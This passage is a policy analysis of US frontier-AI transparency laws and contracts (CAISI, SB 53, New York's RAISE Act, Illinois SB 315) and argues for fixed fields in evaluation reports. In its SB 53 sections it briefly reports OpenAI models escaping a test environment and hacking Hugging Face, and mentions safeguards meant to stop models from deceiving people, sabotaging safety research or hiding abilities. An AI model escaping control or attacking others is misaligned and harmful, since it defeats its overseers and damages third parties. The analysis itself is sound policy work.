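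Political control of the testing agency is another concern. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that CAISI's staff were informally answering to a White House office (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). By then the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Axios had reported in May that the center's previous director was apparently forced out after four days. These reports don't show that anyone changed a test result. But an agency that decides what to publish could delay a bad result for a company the White House favors, and outsiders would have no way to notice. A fixed format and a publication deadline would make such a delay harder.

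According to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, OpenAI called in June 2026 for mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models before release, a rule that would also favor large, well-funded companies. Mandatory testing would remove the need for developers' consent, but it would require a federal law, and that law would have to make publication compulsory too.

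Until then, CAISI could ask for a short public summary and keep the rest of its findings confidential. A term in each agreement might read:

> Within 14 days of a model's public release, CAISI shall publish, for each test it completed before the release, the model version, the safeguards that were on, the tools allowed, the number of questions and attempts, and the average single-attempt score with its 95% range. CAISI may withhold a field for security reasons but shall mark it as withheld. If a developer ends this agreement, CAISI shall announce the date.

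The last sentence would make leaving the agreement slightly damaging to a developer's reputation. Developers might accept the clause because it covers only released models and requires little information that could help an attacker. It would not cover developers' own tests or the second half of item 5.

### Using purchase contracts

The federal government also buys AI and can refuse to pay for it. In March 2026 CAISI signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI will help evaluate models on USAi, a platform where agencies can try out and adopt AI systems. GSA adds that CAISI will help it choose and interpret benchmarks and test models in real government work. The announced terms put duties only on the two agencies, not on the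 companies selling AI. The tests also check whether a model does a job well and securely, not whether it could help someone build a weapon.

An earlier White House memo on political bias in AI, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), comes closer to a reporting rule. It already requires agencies buying a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to request a minimum set of information that includes a model, system or data card. However, it doesn't list the facts a card must contain. For some uses, agencies may also request the results and methods of the vendor's bias tests.

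Under the memo, agencies should make these requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a breach. In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) turned the memo into a standard clause that contractors must pass on to their subcontractors. The department temporarily left out its management and operating contracts, the type under which contractors run most of the national laboratories.

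A purchase contract could require all five sample items in the same way, with a "report or explain" option for a missing human score. But the bias memo is a weak basis for such a clause. Under the memo, additional requests should be directly relevant to truthfulness and political neutrality, and the number of attempts in a virology test has little to do with either. One footnote could help, because it lets agencies use the disclosures more broadly to compare bids if they announce this in the solicitation. A separate memo on dangerous capabilities would be a better basis, and would also avoid the bias memo's expiry date of December 2027.

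The drafter of such a clause would have to deal with several practical problems:

- **Resellers.** Agencies often buy models through other companies, which may not know how the developer tested them. The clause should require the reseller to get the facts from the developer.
- **Publication.** A vendor normally sends its documents to the agency. The public would see the five items only if the contract required the vendor to post them.
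- **Different clauses.** If each agency wrote its own version, a developer could end up reporting in several formats. GSA's *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*, a draft set of standard contract terms, would be a good place for a single version.
- **Updates.** Developers replace models during a contract, so the duty should apply again whenever the agency receives a new version.

A purchasing rule would cover only the models that companies want to sell to the federal government. It would miss models that developers keep for internal use, and it might also leave out some of the most sensitive purchases, since the bias memo exempts national security systems. Agencies that want the newest model may also be reluctant to reject it because the developer left an item blank.

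Developers could also refuse the terms. Allen writes that the administration has retaliated against AI companies for limiting how their technology is used, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that at least one developer will risk losing government business over conditions it rejects. But publishing the number of attempts is a much smaller demand, so most vendors would probably agree to it if every competitor had to do the same.

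## California's SB 53: a binding report with open content

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest developers to publish an account of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, whether or not they consent. Those that don't publish one face a fine, but developers still decide most of what the account contains. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it was the first US state bill on potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI to become law.

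### Who must report, and what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes fine-tuning and other later changes. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. The main documents the law requires are these:

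| Document | Who owes it | Required content | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | How the developer approaches ten matters, including risk thresholds, outside assessment and security | Public |
| Transparency report, basic part | All frontier developers | Seven facts: website, contact method, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use | Public |
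| Transparency report, risk part | Large frontier developers | Summaries of four matters: risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and other steps taken under the framework | Public |
| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | State Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
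| Incident report | All frontier developers | An account of a critical safety incident, normally within 15 days of its discovery | State Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |

The transparency report is due by the time the developer deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so it has some control over when a modified model requires a report.

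Deployment means making the model available to others, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A company therefore never has to produce a transparency report for a model that it uses only internally. The confidential summaries partly fill this gap. Developers must submit them every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and tell the state about. The public can't obtain the summaries under California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services must limit access even among its own staff.

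The definition of catastrophic risk also narrows what the report must cover. It includes only risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A test of whether a model can help a human hacker might fall outside this definition. The report has to cover only assessments the developer conducted under its own framework, so a developer could run other dangerous-capability tests and not mention them.

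### What a summary can leave out

Suppose a large frontier developer published the following account of a new model's risks:

> Under our framework, we assessed whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. It scored 60% on a virology test, and we judged the risk acceptable. An outside firm ran one of our tests. We applied the safeguards our framework requires at this level of risk.

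Each sentence covers one of the four required matters, but the account contains none of the five sample items. Readers wouldn't know whether the model had its safeguards on, how many attempts it got or how human experts scored. A court might decide that four sentences are too few. But SB 53 lets developers choose which facts to report on each topic and doesn't define "summaries", so the state would have trouble proving that a summary of results must include the number of attempts.

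Other parts of the law do list exact facts to report. The state's form for incident reports must have separate fields for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. Transparency reports must give the model's release date and supported languages, and it is easy to check whether they do. A developer that left out the languages would therefore be in clearer breach than one that left out the number of attempts in a bioweapons test.

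SB 53 also lets developers put the required information in a longer document, such as a system card, which saves them from writing it twice. But the law requires no index or fixed order, so a reader may have to search 200 pages to find out whether a summary is missing.

In 2026, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered parts of items 4 and 5, while Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro omitted some of the detail, which is in a report on an earlier model. A reader comparing the two new models would also need that earlier report. SB 53 seems to permit this variation, because a summary need not contain the details.

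Even when developers disclose item 2, the law doesn't make their disclosures comparable. Anthropic's single-attempt scores on hacking challenges and OpenAI's best-of-twelve scores both count as "results" under SB 53.

### Redactions and misleading statements

A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must keep the unredacted information for five years but doesn't have to send it to the state.

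These would be good rules for a report with fixed fields. But in a summary, a developer can hide the number of attempts by not mentioning it, and then it has no redaction to explain and nothing to retain. The five-year retention duty covers test logs only if the developer has redacted information from them in a published document.

The ban on misleading statements could cover some omissions. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

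OpenAI's two scores for GPT-6 Astra on TroubleshootingBench, one adjusted for refusals and one not, illustrate how this might work. If OpenAI had published only the lower, unadjusted score as evidence that the model was safe, the state could have argued that this was misleading. But it would have had to prove that the difference was material, and OpenAI could have replied that the score was accurate and its scoring method reasonable. If the report had a required field for refusals, the state would only have to show that OpenAI had left it blank.

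### Who enforces the law

SB 53's civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers, and only California's attorney general can sue for it. The amount depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, or about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. SB 53 doesn't specify whether a report that lacks all four summaries counts as one violation or four, and the penalty doesn't automatically grow with each day of delay. The penalty section also doesn't provide for a court order to complete the report, which would be more useful to readers than a fine.

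No agency has a specific duty to read the transparency reports. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports and, from 2027, publish anonymized totals each year, but it has no similar duty for public risk assessments.

SB 53 also gives no agency the power to specify what a summary must contain. The Office of Emergency Services can adopt regulations that let developers follow equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. The Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update three definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. Anyone who wants the five items reported therefore has to persuade the legislature to add them to SB 53, whose text New York's law largely matches, or persuade developers to report them voluntarily.

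### Making a checklist binding through a framework

A developer could make the five items legally binding on itself. SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". They must then comply with their frameworks, and a breach carries the same penalty of up to $1 million. If a developer wrote the following promise into its framework, the attorney general could enforce it:

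> For every dangerous-capability evaluation in a transparency report, we will state the model version, the active safeguards, and the tools, prompts and other help provided. We will also state the number of questions, the attempts per question, the scoring rule, the average single-attempt score with a 95% range, the human score, and the result that would have changed our release decision. If we leave out any of these facts, we will say so and explain why.

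A developer could also promise to follow STREAM, the more detailed checklist for chemical and biological tests. Neither promise would require amending SB 53 or creating a new regulator. Vaguer promises, such as one to document evaluations "in a consistent fashion", also become binding, but they remain as easy to satisfy as before.

SB 53 doesn't require a developer to adopt the checklist. A developer might sufficiently describe its approach by writing, "We review relevant standards every year and adopt those we find useful." The law doesn't define industry-consensus best practices. A company could deny that any exist for reporting evaluations, since STREAM is a proposal by researchers and NIST's guidance on benchmark evaluations is voluntary.

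A clause on transparency reports makes the indirect path harder. Under it, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practices. A company would probably cite this clause to defend a thin report. That defense should be much weaker if the company had promised more in its framework, because the duty to follow the framework is separate.

Developers can also change their promises. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Read literally, this would let a company drop its reporting checklist just before releasing a model and explain the decision up to a month later. The company would suffer some embarrassment, but it might prefer that to reporting an awkward result.

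A bigger problem is that the threat of a penalty discourages exact promises. A company that promises to report single-attempt scores gives the attorney general an easy case if it forgets one, so promising only "appropriate detail" is safer. Developers might accept the risk if their competitors did the same. The Frontier Model Forum could draft one clause for all its members, which would also make their results more comparable. If each company wrote its own clause, they could all keep their promises and still report scores in different units.

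### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a public dispute began over whether OpenAI had followed its own framework. OpenAI released a new coding model on February 5, along with the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026). Chief executive Sam Altman said the model was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk category in the company's Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI uses to classify and manage risks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

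OpenAI had committed in its framework to special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. The safeguards are meant to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in proxy tests, which measure related abilities, and that internal experts agreed. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card.

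Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Encode was a sponsor of SB 53, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, so Calvin isn't neutral. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. It also pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

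The dispute somewhat supports the indirect path. Nolan reports that OpenAI defended itself publicly by saying it had complied with its framework, not by claiming it was free to depart from it. Critics could also compare the framework with the system card because both were public.

But the complaint also shows how hard it is to enforce a loosely worded promise. The exact form of item 5 would have required OpenAI to name, before testing, a result that would count as long-range autonomy. The Midas Project could then have compared that result with the published score. A promise to report the number of attempts would be even easier to check, since no one would need to judge how autonomous a model is.

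OpenAI's use of the system card to clarify its framework is also worrying. If a company can resolve an ambiguity in its own favor on release day, readers can't be sure from the framework what the company has promised. A court might treat such a clarification as a material change that needs a published justification, but SB 53 doesn't define "material change."

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state laws on AI safety but would not confirm or deny an investigation. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had followed this part of its framework. As of early December, the attorney general does not appear to have announced any action on the complaint, but an investigation could still be under way. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53's requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary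 safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

### A lawsuit under older laws

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a different matter on November 16, 2026. In July, OpenAI models had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the lawsuit as the first by a state over the recent cyberattacks by AI models.

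California's lawsuit claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Press accounts mention no claim under SB 53, possibly because the law didn't fit the incident. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and the law's other definitions of such an incident are also narrow. OpenAI also had no duty to publish a transparency report on the models, because it was still testing them internally.

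The lawsuit could still affect reporting. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta called OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive. If a court agrees, the state could also use the Unfair Competition Law against misleading claims in system cards. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, a court order to change OpenAI's practices, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct. The order and the surrender of profits could matter far more to OpenAI than SB 53's fines. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

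The attorney general also subpoenaed OpenAI for information. Bonta's office said the extent of the problem was still unclear because OpenAI hadn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). An attorney general can use a subpoena to seek facts that no report contains, but Bonta served this one after the hack, and OpenAI had not fully answered it when he sued.

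### Trust but verify

SB 53 follows an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify". The legislature cited that report in its findings. In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a study by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and 11 colleagues on how to put laws like SB 53 into practice. The study describes an "evidence dilemma": acting too early could lock in bad policies, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. It therefore argues that companies should design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the companies' claims.

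Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frontier AI frameworks among the choices California must make at the start. That choice will determine whether the indirect path is of much use. The team has close ties to the people who will make these choices. After working on the study, one author joined the Office of Emergency Services, another joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group joined OpenAI.

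SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their reports. The attorney general can investigate a suspected violation, and the law protects employees who report certain dangers or violations. But no official repeats a developer's tests or routinely compares the transparency report with the test logs. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had included third-party audits in an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 53 does not include them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). In February 2026 Wiener said it was too soon to judge the law but predicted that audit requirements could return under the next governor.

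In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued that industry should not "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The laws create a compulsory register of auditors and a voluntary credential for independent verification organizations. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that they don't require developers to hire an auditor or a verification organization.

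AB 1405 specifies what auditors' reports must contain more exactly than SB 53 does for developers' reports. An audit report must state its scope and objectives and give the results with supporting documentation. Auditors must keep the report and documentation for at least ten years. These rules cover audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. If a framework included the five items, an auditor could therefore check whether the company had a reliable system for reporting them.

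Audits would make the published facts more trustworthy, but they wouldn't fix thin summaries on their own, because somebody would still have to decide which facts to publish. An auditor could confirm that a model scored 60% on a virology test, and the public still wouldn't know how many attempts the model got.

### The case for leaving the content open

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. SB 53 names no benchmark, so developers can replace an outdated test without waiting for the legislature. Its broad wording also covers new kinds of evaluation, such as tests scored by correlation instead of by the number of correct answers.

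This objection, like Anthropic's similar one, is a good argument against writing test names or passing scores into a statute, but a much weaker argument against requiring the five items. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology already reviews the 10^26 and $500 million thresholds every year to keep them current. The legislature could ask it to review a list of reporting items too, and let it update the list without a new bill.

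Open content also conflicts with the law's purpose as Singer and colleagues see it, which is to produce evidence for future policy. Suppose legislators want to know whether models became more capable of assisting with biological weapons between 2026 and 2027. If developers report different scores each year and leave out the test conditions, legislators will not get a clear answer from the summaries.

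### Proposals to change the law

In August 2026, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. It was the first major AI lab to ask for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation. It also wanted developers to monitor these models for potential serious incidents and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout development. These changes would address the Hugging Face hack, but they wouldn't make transparency reports more specific.

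On September 18 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law. One question was whether California should require outside verification of frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). No law enacted in 2026 appears to have changed the contents of the transparency report.

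The recommendations came out in November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state, not the companies, would set baseline standards, and that independent testing would be required throughout a model's training, development and deployment. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would license auditors and might assign them to evaluations, so companies could not choose their own. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that auditors would have to give state regulators their unredacted findings.

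The proposed standards would cover transparency as well as safety and security, so they are the best opportunity in California to require the five items. The state could require each item for every test in a transparency report and set a common unit for the scores. Sending unredacted findings to regulators would not be enough, because the public would still see only the developer's summary. The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will probably decide whether to sign any that pass.

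## New York and Illinois: rulemaking power and compulsory audits

New York might be able to require the five sample items without a new bill, because its frontier AI law lets a new state office make rules. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on March 27, 2026. The final text, S. 8828, adopts California's transparency report requirements almost word for word, including the four summaries and the option of putting them in a system card. Its thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million also match California's. A thin account of a virology test that met California's requirements would probably meet New York's too, unless the new office requires more.

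### The new office

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is part of New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks and insurers. In September 2026, Governor Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who used to run compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* adds that DFS staff were already working on the law and that more full-time hires would follow.

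The state budget includes $10.4 million to carry out the law, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. Large frontier developers will cover the office's costs in proportional shares, though the law doesn't specify how to calculate them. If ten companies split $10.4 million equally, each would pay about $1 million. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, the office can also get technical help from a new center at Binghamton University, which will evaluate AI systems independently and review developers' frameworks with DIGIT.

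As of early December, DIGIT does not appear to have proposed any rule on the contents of transparency reports. It has opened a portal where large developers must register by January 1, and DFS has issued guidance telling them to file summaries of internal-use risks within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

### Does the rulemaking power cover evaluation items?

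The office's power comes from a two-sentence section, New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026). The section allows the office to make rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The office also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines that they will promote safety and transparency in line with the law's purpose. The section gives an open-ended list of examples: information after a safety incident, "sharing plans and protocols", and sending frameworks to the office.

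A developer could argue that this covers only procedure. Under the law, the office "may consider" additional requirements, which is weaker than a power to impose them. None of the examples concerns the contents of an evaluation report, and courts often interpret a general phrase in light of the examples that follow it. The legislature also let the office decide the form and contents of a company's disclosure statement under the registration rules, but put no such wording in the section on transparency reports.

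The law's history also supports the developer's case. The version Hochul signed in 2025 required developers to describe their testing procedures in detail, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Hochul had already proposed replacing the bill with text nearly identical to SB 53, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported, and the legislature later agreed. The developer would argue that an office can't use a rule to restore a requirement the legislature removed.

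The office would have good arguments that "may consider" lets it adopt a requirement. It needs no permission to think about one, so the phrase would otherwise be pointless. Nor can the phrase mean only that the office may suggest changes to the legislature, because another section already requires it to do so in its annual report. In the law's findings, the legislature wrote that not all developers provide consistent and sufficient information, and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures". SB 53 has similar findings but no comparable rulemaking power.

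The office could also cite the history in its favor. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". A list of exact items would be a reasonable response to that objection. The amendment that brought in California's wording also gave the office its rulemaking power, which suggests that the legislature wanted more than a copy of SB 53. The New York State Senate's press release *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists issuing "rules and regulations" among the office's jobs, but it doesn't specify their subject, and a court would give it little weight.

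The office's safest argument probably rests on its power to implement the law. RAISE already requires summaries of risk assessments and their results, but defines neither "summaries" nor "results". A rule explaining what an adequate summary contains would put an existing duty into practice. This argument is stronger for some of the five items than for others:

| Sample item | Existing duty that the office could cite | Likely objection |
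|---|---|---|
| 1. Model version and safeguards | Summarize assessments of risk from the model being deployed | Few, because the developer knows both facts |
| 2. Attempts and scoring rule | Summarize the results | The single-attempt average is a new figure, though easy to calculate from the logs |
| 3. Tools, prompts and other help | Summarize the assessments | Prompts may be trade secrets or help attackers |
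| 4. Number of questions and uncertainty | Summarize the results | The law doesn't require any particular statistics |
| 5. Human score and decisive result | Define risk thresholds in the framework, and review assessments before deployment | A human comparison could require a new study |

A court is more likely to accept a rule that makes developers report tests they have already run than one that changes how they test. The office could therefore have some confidence in requiring developers to report the number of attempts and the average single-attempt score. It would have less confidence in requiring every developer to also report a score for the same larger number of attempts, because some would have to run extra tests. This makes New York's power better suited to itemized disclosure than to fully comparable disclosure.

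### Two other places for the items

The office could add the items to the disclosure statement that large developers must file when they register. The section reproduced in New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office" and bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current one. As written, this is close to the approval requirement that worked well for drug trials. Developers must also renew the statement whenever the information in it materially changes, so a statement with evaluation results would need an update for each major model.

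This would stretch the section a long way, however. The facts it lists are the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and a court would probably expect any additions to resemble them. The penalty is also only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed, but it need not publish their statements.

The framework is a more promising place to require reporting items. New York requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten matters as in California, such as risk thresholds. A rule could define "in detail" as requiring the framework to state, for each threshold, which test results would cross it and which facts the developer will publish about the test. The developer would then have to comply with its own framework or risk a penalty. It would still choose the tests and thresholds, and the rule would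 only stop it from describing them vaguely. This would address the objection, which a developer might raise, that the law leaves it free to choose its practices.

### A precedent in cybersecurity

DFS has written detailed technical rules before. Its cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR Part 500, took effect in 2017 and applies to banks, insurers and other companies that need a license from the department. With some exceptions, they must appoint a qualified person to run their security program, test their defenses by simulated attack at least once a year, and report certain incidents within 72 hours. The statutes behind the regulation give the department broad powers over financial companies but do not list these controls. DFS wrote them itself and revised them substantially in 2023.

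The annual filing under Part 500 resembles "report or explain". By April 15 each year, a company must either certify that it materially complied with the regulation or acknowledge that it did not and identify the sections it failed to meet. The company's highest-ranking executive and its head of information security sign it, and the company keeps the supporting records for five years. The office could copy most of this for AI evaluations.

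The precedent is stronger evidence that the New York Department of Financial Services (DFS) can draft such a rule than that the office has the authority to adopt one. In legislative testimony, DFS reported adopting or amending 54 regulations and issuing 98 pieces of guidance since August 2021. But its authority over AI developers comes from the RAISE Act and is much narrower than its authority over banks, whose licenses it can suspend or revoke. The office could first publish the five items as guidance, which would be quicker than a rule but not binding.

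### New York's penalties

New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large frontier developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. California's limit is $1 million per violation. The penalties apply to developers that fail to publish a required "compliant document", make certain misleading statements, fail to report incidents or breach their own frameworks. A transparency report that omits a field required by a valid rule would probably not be compliant, so the attorney general could seek a penalty without proving that the omission misled anyone.

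The attorney general may also be able to make a developer complete its report. RAISE preserves remedies under other laws, and section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law allows the attorney general to seek a court order against repeated or persistent illegality in business. A court might therefore order a developer that left the same field blank in several reports to fill it in, which would help readers more than a fine.

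In November 2026 Attorney General Letitia James created a unit to lead enforcement of RAISE and other AI safety laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). DIGIT would write the rule and receive developers' filings, but the attorney general would decide whether to sue over a bad transparency report, and this split could cause problems. Even if DIGIT never adopted a rule, it could make omissions visible by publishing a table of which developers had reported each of the five items. The table could appear in DIGIT's annual reports, which are due from January 2028 and may include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

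Some New York lawmakers want much larger fines. A proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would allow fines of up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. The bill would also require annual outside audits and require a senior officer to certify filings. It would cover developers that had spent more than $1 billion on their models over three years, which could bring in well-funded companies with little revenue. The daily fines would make it expensive to omit a reporting item only if a law or rule required that item.

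### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. The law resembles those of California and New York but also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). An early version of New York's bill had a similar requirement, according to MultiState's *The RAISE Act*, but the final law does not include it.

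In Illinois, developers' duty to make disclosures to the state and the rules on whistleblowers take effect on January 1, 2027. The framework and audit duties begin on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* gives the same date for audits. Hoodline's *Illinois puts big AI on the hot seat* (2026), a news report from before the signing, gives 2027 as the start of audits, but the two law firms are more likely to be right.

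The auditor mainly checks whether the developer followed its own framework. If the framework commits the developer to a biological-weapons test before each release, the auditor can look for evidence that the test took place, and check who reviewed the result and whether the required safeguards were on at launch. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the test was good. Under a federal bill, *The Frontier Act* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, licensed reviewers would instead assess whether the framework itself was adequate.

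Hoodline reports that the developer must publish a suitably redacted version of the audit report and send copies to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. Officials will need the unredacted version to judge the redactions, so if their copies are redacted too, they will have to ask the developer for it.

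### How independent the auditor will be

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. Someone outside the company does look at its records, but the developer hires the auditor, and an auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. The market will also be very small at first because only a few companies need these audits. Many of the people qualified to do them have probably worked for a developer or hope to.

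Financial auditing has the same problem and several partial remedies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the US public companies they audit, makes a board committee responsible for hiring the auditor, and requires the lead partner to rotate off after five years. Illinois could apply similar limits to AI auditors, including barring firms from auditing evaluations they designed or ran. California has proposed that the state might assign auditors, which would do more because an auditor would no longer depend on the developer for its next contract.

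### Could an audit catch a missing item?

Suppose a developer's framework promises to "test every new model for biological risk and publish a summary of the results". Its system card reports a score of 60% on a virology test and nothing else. The auditor checks the logs and finds that the developer ran the test before release, gave the model ten attempts per question and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. The developer passes the audit because it published a summary and the score is accurate, even though readers still don't know the model had ten attempts per question.

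A diligent auditor might mention them anyway, but the audit report would probably treat this as a suggestion, and the developer might redact it from the public version. In a compliance audit, the auditor can find a broken promise or a false statement, but has no standard for faulting a developer that omits the number of attempts unless a rule or the framework requires it.

If the framework did include the five items, the auditor could compare every published figure with the logs, confirm that the developer had specified before testing which result would be decisive, and look for tests that the developer ran but left out of the system card. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* says the law includes requirements on access for audits, but an auditor would need to see the full list of tests as well as the logs of those the developer reported.

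New York's rulemaking power and Illinois's compulsory audits complement each other. A developer will probably publish one framework for all three states, since the laws ask for much the same contents. If a New York rule required the developer to put the five items in that framework, the Illinois auditor would have to check from 2028 that the developer had done what it committed to there. The auditor would not have to check items required only in New York transparency reports, because the Illinois audit does not test compliance with New York law. A New York rule should therefore cover both the framework and the transparency reports.

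### How a New York rule might read

The office could draft the rule along these lines:

> 1. A large frontier developer shall include in each transparency report a table with one row for every test it used to assess catastrophic risk from the model.
> 2. Each row shall state:
>    - the model version tested, any difference from the deployed version, and the safeguards active during the test;
>    - the attempts per question, the scoring rule, the treatment of refusals and the average single-attempt score;
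>    - the tools, prompts and other help provided, and the limits on time and computing;
>    - the number of questions used, the number in the full test, and the 95% range of the score;
>    - the number, qualifications and score of any people who took the same test;
>    - the result, fixed in advance, that would have changed the deployment decision.
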